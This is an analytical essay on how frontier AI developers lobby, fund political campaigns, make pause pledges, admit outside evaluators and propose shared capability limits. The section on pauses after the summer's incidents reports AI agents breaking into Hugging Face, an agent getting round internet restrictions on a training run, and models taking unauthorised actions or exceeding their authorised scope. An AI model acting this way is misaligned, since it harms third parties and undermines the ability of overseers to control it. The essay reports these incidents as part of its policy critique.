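The larger dispute has been over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to freeze state AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the freeze 99 to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

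CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues that preempting state AI rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a December debate, saying that the aim was a consistent national approach because conflicting state rules are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

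A developer can prefer one national law to fifty state laws and still want restraint. A national law would probably relieve competitive pressure better, because it would bind every American rival on the same terms. But a developer that wants to remove the state laws before Congress has replaced them is asking for fewer common limits than it already has. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025, when there was no federal safety law to replace them. In its June proposal, Anthropic opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. In November, Amodei went further and said a federal law should primarily set a minimum, leaving states free to demand more. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law.

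### Money in the midterm elections

Two networks of political groups fought over these questions before the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants a national framework. Public First wants stricter rules. The table lists the main donations linked to AI developers. Anthropic (2026) announced its own. The others come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

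| Giver | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | The company's |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PAC | $1 million | His own |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | Their own |
| Greg Brockman | MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC | $25 million | His own |
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm | Leading the Future | $50 million | An investor in OpenAI and its founders |

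Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million and barred the group from using it to influence elections. The restriction has a limited effect, because the group can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Still, Anthropic was paying people to argue for the kind of rules it had requested.

The most fiercely contested race was that of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June. OpenAI's president funded Leading the Future, which helped defeat Bores, even though OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act six months before the primary.

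OpenAI said the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. That distinction is fair for a junior employee, or for Andreessen and Horowitz, whose politics OpenAI doesn't control, but it is less persuasive for Brockman, who runs the company with Altman and later signed the White House's safety accord on its behalf. Legislators who hear OpenAI ask for rules can also see which candidates its president helped to fund.

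Brockman has said that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". In September he dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. According to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*, he told staff that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". OpenAI's employees had objected strongly, which is to their credit. But the distraction he described is only a reason to stop funding the campaign, and doesn't imply that the campaign was wrong.

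OpenAI has much more to explain than Anthropic under the test that Pelham failed when its lobbyists fought the six-month limit. There is no evidence that OpenAI's requests were insincere, but its president backed a group that was helping candidates who might refuse those requests.

### Rules that suit the companies asking for them

Anthropic's requests to governments have attracted a different suspicion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual course of regulation, and The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his theory to Amodei's September essay. The leading AI companies already employ the lawyers,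 security staff and testers that a certification system would require, but a start-up might not be able to afford them.

Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so supporting it was hardly an attack on start-ups. The FRONTIER Act also places its heaviest duties on the biggest companies. amuseonx accepts this but warns that the government might license only a handful of organisations to judge safety plans, which could leave a growing company waiting months for an appointment. The bill's sponsors anticipated some of this, and would have the Government Accountability Office examine the market for assessors every year.

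The developer's excuse depends less on why it made a request than on what the request would achieve. If the courier calls the police partly because she hopes for a reward, she has still sought help. But if she asks them only to arrest a competing courier, she hasn't tried to free herself from the threat. Nor has a developer that asks for rules under which the leaders keep racing and only newcomers drop out. Testing and certification rules are open to the suspicion that they serve this purpose, since they add little to what a leading company already spends. A 90-day wait is much less open to it, because the company with the best model would lose the most, so it would be an odd way for Anthropic to entrench itself.

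Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, doubts that the companies should be writing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. He is particularly scathing about embedded evaluators. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can fine them. He predicts that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of what the person at the next desk earns will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with its client Enron.

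Karpf is right about voluntary evaluators, and Amodei now largely agrees with him. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and asked for compulsory rules. Karpf still objects to the industry shaping those rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already hold AI companies liable much more aggressively. That would be worth trying, but suing after the harm is done does little to help a company that fears what its rival will build next month.

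Karpf's objection also strengthens the duty to ask. If companies can't restrain one another, as he believes, a developer that wants the race to slow has more reason to ask someone who can restrain them all. It can hand over its evidence, say which limits it would accept, and let legislators who owe it nothing write the statute.

### What the government answered

President Trump answered Amodei's September essay within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and repeated that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied publicly that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

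On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to make sure their systems don't break into other people's computers. After the meeting, Trump said the industry needed no government guardrails and could police itself because its leaders "love our country".

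The companies had asked the government to require outside scrutiny, but the government instead invited them to arrange it themselves. Amodei welcomed the accord for encouraging steps similar to his idea of embedded evaluators. But Dunmore can break the accord without penalty, so it gives Pelham no assurance that Dunmore will comply and does almost nothing to reduce the pressure to race.

The administration had opposed state rules too. In February it wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died after the letter.

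The government refused to set a general rule but was willing to hold back particular models. Axios reports that officials intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to new models over fears of cyberattacks, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

Congress had passed nothing by December. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the November elections, the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not preempt stricter state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when a company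 uses AI to build better AI. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. More than two dozen members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety.

### Asking again, and asking the public

A developer could now say that it asked the government for help and was refused, like a defendant whom the police turned away. That is true of the president. If he vetoes a speed limit on AI development, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With every seat filled and voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. They would normally need four Republicans just to bring a bill to a vote in the Senate.

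Those numbers make a federal speed limit unlikely before the president's term ends in January 2029, but they don't meet Lauterpacht's threshold of no reasonable possibility. The industry wanted a freeze on state laws and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it, so Republicans will sometimes vote against the industry on AI. The president changed his practice twice in one summer when a particular model frightened his officials. California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier safety laws without him. Democrats have just taken full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia, who beat a sitting senator by more than two to one in his primary, plans to bring his bill back in Utah. A large state could impose a wait on every company that does business within its borders, at least until a court or Congress stopped it, though no state could bind a laboratory in China.

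The president's refusal is therefore a reason to ask other officials and the voters who elect them. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good. Voters' opinions can influence politicians more than donations do. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

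Much of this public anger is about data centres and jobs, though, and a voter who wants fewer data centres has not necessarily asked for a 90-day wait between models. Somebody has to explain to voters how speed is connected to danger, and the companies know the most about it. Anthropic's $40 million for public education is a serious attempt, but the company has spent it through an intermediary that its opponents can dismiss as Anthropic's tool.

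A developer might answer that its support would hurt the cause, and this objection has some merit. Groups on both sides of the AI debate largely withdrew from contested races before November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to such races in the general election. Campaign observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. But a company can help without endorsing any candidate. It can publish what its models did in dangerous tests, send its chief scientist to testify for a named bill, and tell the executives who represent it to stop funding the other side.

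## What developers have said about pausing and what they have done

A developer that has asked the government to restrain its rivals still has to explain how it dealt with those rivals itself. Most of the leading companies have said at some point that they would slow down, or would like to, under certain conditions. The wording of those conditions matters, because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can tell when the conditions have been met.

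### Promises before 2026

OpenAI made one of the earliest promises in its 2018 charter. The company feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people) could become a race that left no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. The trigger would typically be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

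OpenAI's promise is generous because the rival doesn't have to offer anything in return. But an outsider could never show that the promise's conditions had been met, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, and nobody can measure whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI.

In 2022, Anthropic had just finished training the first Claude when Amodei decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei said afterwards that he suspected it was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He did not make his restraint conditional on OpenAI holding back too, so it was not an attempt at agreement.

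In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The hosts of the podcast Hard Fork asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whether he could tell his engineers to pause. He answered that this would mean little if others carried on, and that he saw no effective way to do it without governments. Yet the letter had already specified who should stop, what and for how long, which is more than most developers have done since. Pichai could have accepted those terms on condition that named rivals did the same, or suggested better ones. Elon Musk signed the letter and, four months later, announced his own AI company, now called SpaceXAI.

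In May 2023, OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the leading developers "could collectively agree" to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. It did not specify the rate. This was more than three years before Amodei's essay on pacing, so OpenAI can't claim that it hadn't thought of a joint slowdown.

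### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, the company would not train or release models above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing.

Anthropic has since loosened its safety policy. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that by May 2025, when Anthropic released its first model with third-level protections, it had set only general capability thresholds for ASL-4 and had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said the company had changed the system in October 2024.

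Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, went much further. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* considered a case in which Anthropic had a two-month lead but could not show that its next model was safe. It would then have to delay until it had a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or had used up the two months. The commenter thought that Anthropic would probably look for the easiest fixes first under such pressure.

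This rule resembles the earlier argument that a pause is safe if it is shorter than the developer's lead. But it requires least of Anthropic when the race is closest and companies are most tempted to cut corners. It also depends on Anthropic's own estimates of its lead and the risk. Under the old pledge, outsiders could at least have asked whether the promised safeguards existed, but now they would also need to know how far behind the other companies were.

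In his November essay, Amodei said he believes companies can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attached no condition about rivals. The two commitments may be compatible, since the essay's is about whether safe AI is possible at all and the other is about a particular model without adequate safeguards. But the essay's promise applies only if Anthropic's leaders change their minds, and nobody outside the company can check whether they have.

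### From Davos to 12 September

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He said he thought so. On a panel with Hassabis, Amodei said that he too would prefer a slower timetable, but that America's adversaries were building the same technology and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He added that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the race would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

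A single small laboratory could prevent Hassabis's condition from being met. Amodei's condition was easier to check because export rules are public, though he didn't say how much smuggling would count as failure. His remark also weakens any later plea that approaching Google would have been futile, because he thought an agreement with his closest competitor was achievable and saw China as the only obstacle. The two companies could have drafted that agreement in January, to take effect once his condition about chips was met.

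Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It promised that its research institute would help build the systems a credible pause would need. Others could check whether the institute had done this work, but having the option to pause does not commit anyone to use it. The Internet Governance Project objected in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) that people already know roughly what such systems require, and that the hard part is getting rivals, especially rival states, to commit to them.

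OpenAI took a different position in a report published the day before Anthropic's statement. It said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in another post for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

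On 12 September, the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" at ten in the morning. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed early in the afternoon. In the evening, Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

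None of the other three attached a condition, so none made a promise that could later require them to act. Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that people would remain in control of them, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports. That condition is demanding, but he did not say who would judge the case.

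David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, which was a fair test whatever his motives. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

By then both companies had stopped some of their work for their own reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own,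 one involving unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got round the internet restrictions on a training run and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

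These decisions required sacrifices, and they show that a frontier developer can stop. A company that paused twice in two months and remained among the leaders will find it harder to argue that any pause would be ruinous. But OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because their own systems had misbehaved. Neither asked other developers to join, or said at the time that it would stay paused if they did.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. They gave this as a reason for shared standards. It would also have been a good reason to approach the other laboratories in September, when OpenAI could have offered its own pause in return.

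Google has reported no comparable pause. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and says that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on its AI products, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". These releases did not break any promise, because Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if everyone joined, and not everyone has. Further releases would also be consistent with his statement as long as some developers have not joined.

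### Six weeks, fourteen days and a doubled pace

Anthropic's delay of its next model was different, because no incident prompted it. Amodei announced that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, would begin in January instead of November. Anthropic would use the time to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It also paused new general releases of frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

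The company also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on more capable successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require the same kind of wait of everyone, but for 60 to 90 days.

Amodei presented these steps as demonstrating principles he hoped would become law, so they do more to promote a joint slowdown than the summer pauses did. They still fall short of the gradual exchange of concessions that Osgood proposed, because Amodei didn't say what Anthropic would do if OpenAI and Google also waited 14 days. He could have offered, for example, to extend Anthropic's wait to 30 days if they did.

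Figures from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, help in judging the size of the concession. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and reported on 5 November that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

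Even if Anthropic made no progress during its six-week delay, an assumption that exaggerates the delay's effect, 46 weeks at 1.9 times its old speed would produce as much progress as it used to make in 87 weeks. The delay would offset only a small part of the acceleration. The 14-day rule may matter even less, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

Most of the year METR studied came before Amodei's September essay, so it would be unfair to conclude from METR's report that Anthropic ignored its own call to slow down. Anthropic also invited METR in, and the findings embarrassed the company. Scripps News put the contrast in its headline, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the findings meant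 Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If she is right, Anthropic should explain what the policy now requires of it and whether six weeks is enough.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised a report on where the company stands relative to the policy. He also defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that the causes of the acceleration are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one for keeping the details from the public, but not necessarily from an inspector sworn to secrecy.

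### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised to do the same. By mid-October, six METR staff had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks or incidents. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

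METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with the lowest level, is reviewing one part of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

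OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

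Each organisation will see only what OpenAI thinks its task requires, which is less than an employee would see. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI described the arrangement as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the company will treat this first phase as a step towards fuller access.

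These evaluators will probably learn a good deal about whether the models are safe. It is less clear whether they could verify a pause, because OpenAI has not asked any of its four evaluators to check how fast it is developing models. METR is better placed to verify a pause at Anthropic. Its six people may well be able to see when pretraining starts, if Anthropic lets them look and publish the date. Allowing this would be a very small burden on Anthropic and would answer much of Tech Trenches' complaint that outsiders can't check the delay.

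### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki asked developers to commit to shared limits that they would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring their models. This is the most specific public proposal that any of the companies has made to its rivals.

He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen, with lower values meaning better prediction. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37 per cent, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47 per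 cent. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where this probability is about 50 per cent.

His example of a milestone was a successor to the current method of monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He thought a sudden series of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubted that safety research would keep up.

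The proposal has technical problems, several of which Pachocki acknowledged. Companies test perplexity on different texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time. A limit based on perplexity alone would have done little to slow that progress.

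More basically, nobody could accept the proposal as it stands, because Pachocki gave no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, and didn't say who would verify compliance. The post of 30 November didn't fill these gaps. Altman and Brockman also called for changing limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and said companies should show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

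OpenAI could turn this into an offer, for example by promising not to train any model below 0.70 before July 2027, provided that Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI made the same promise on a shared test. The companies would first have to agree on the test, which could take months, but doing so would start negotiations between them.

OpenAI's rivals had mixed first responses to its proposed metric. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common yardstick. Researchers at Google DeepMind observed that a low score does not prove a model accurate, and Microsoft's head of AI said that scores from different laboratories were not directly comparable. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) called the proposal "a public challenge" to rivals, but reported no response from any of them to the proposed limits.

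### Scoring the companies

The table compares the four companies whose leaders endorsed pacing in September against the seven steps that Pelham had to take. It covers the companies' public conduct up to early December 2026.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States exact terms | Partly: a 60-to-90-day wait, as a proposed law | Partly: common limits, but no figures | No | No |
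| Puts them to rivals directly | Unknown; no public offer | Unknown; a general public appeal | Unknown; no public offer | Unknown; no public offer |
| Answers rivals' proposals | Partly: welcomed OpenAI's measure | Partly: matched the pledge on evaluators, in words | Partly: endorsed Amodei's essay | Partly: endorsed Amodei's essay |
| Accepts inspection | Mostly: METR has broad access | Partly: four evaluators with narrower access | Unknown | Unknown |
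| Bears a cost first | Yes: the six-week delay | Yes: published sensitive figures | None known | None known |
| Does not work against agreement elsewhere | Partly: funds support for regulation, but calls a pause undesirable | No: its president funded opponents of regulation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stops when its condition is met | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

OpenAI gets its mark for accepting a disadvantage because it published its perplexity figures to help others agree on limits, which gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. The September pause does not count towards that mark, because the company stopped to deal with its own safety problems. Anthropic's mark for its delay is more debatable, because the company also wanted the extra time for its own security.

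Nobody can fail the last step until someone has stated a condition precise enough to meet, so the "untested" marks don't count in anyone's favor.

The public knows least about the second step, which is the most important one. The best-documented direct approach between two of these companies concerned a merger, not a pause. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI's board, which had just dismissed Altman, had asked Amodei about replacing him and merging the two companies. Amodei declined. A merger would have removed one competitor, and the episode shows that directors of rival laboratories can contact each other quickly when they want to. The companies may have discussed a slowdown privately since then, and the consumers' antitrust lawsuit gives them a reason to keep such talks private.

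Amodei's theory of how to influence rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top", may also help explain why Anthropic has made no offer. When a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This probably works for evaluators and published risk reports, which make a company more attractive to work for. It is less likely to work for slowing down, because a company that slows down gives its competitors an advantage. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

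### Share sales and real costs

Critics think the companies' restraint is mostly advertising. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already told investors in October, in a list of risks, that it was delaying a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, shortly before the sale.

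The timing is weaker evidence for the accusation than it seems. Anthropic disclosed the delay before it sold the shares and publicised it only afterwards, so the announcement could not have raised the price the first investors paid. Tech Trenches also concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret. The accusation hardly applies to OpenAI, because the company had postponed its own share sale.

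The better criticism is that the companies have chosen what to slow and for how long, and have kept releasing products. The Washington Post made a similar observation about OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general cites 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these claims in court, but a company that pauses after its agents break into someone else's computers is doing little more than anyone would expect.

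Defenders can point to actions that a company interested only in publicity would have avoided. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who often criticises the company, thanked it for publishing its perplexity figures and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. Opinion inside the companies also seems to have changed quickly. In June, OpenAI stressed that governments must set the rules, and by November it was asking its competitors to agree on limits. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me" in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

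Both readings fit most of the evidence. OpenAI's change of position seems too awkward to be pure advertising, and Anthropic has let METR publish unflattering findings. But neither company has yet offered its rivals terms they could accept, although both have had enough time to write them.

According to Mowshowitz, Scott Alexander has made the much easier request that Amodei say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz makes the same request and suspects that Amodei would not favour such a pause. Amodei could answer without delaying a model or negotiating with anyone. Hassabis was asked nearly the same question in Davos and answered it on the spot.
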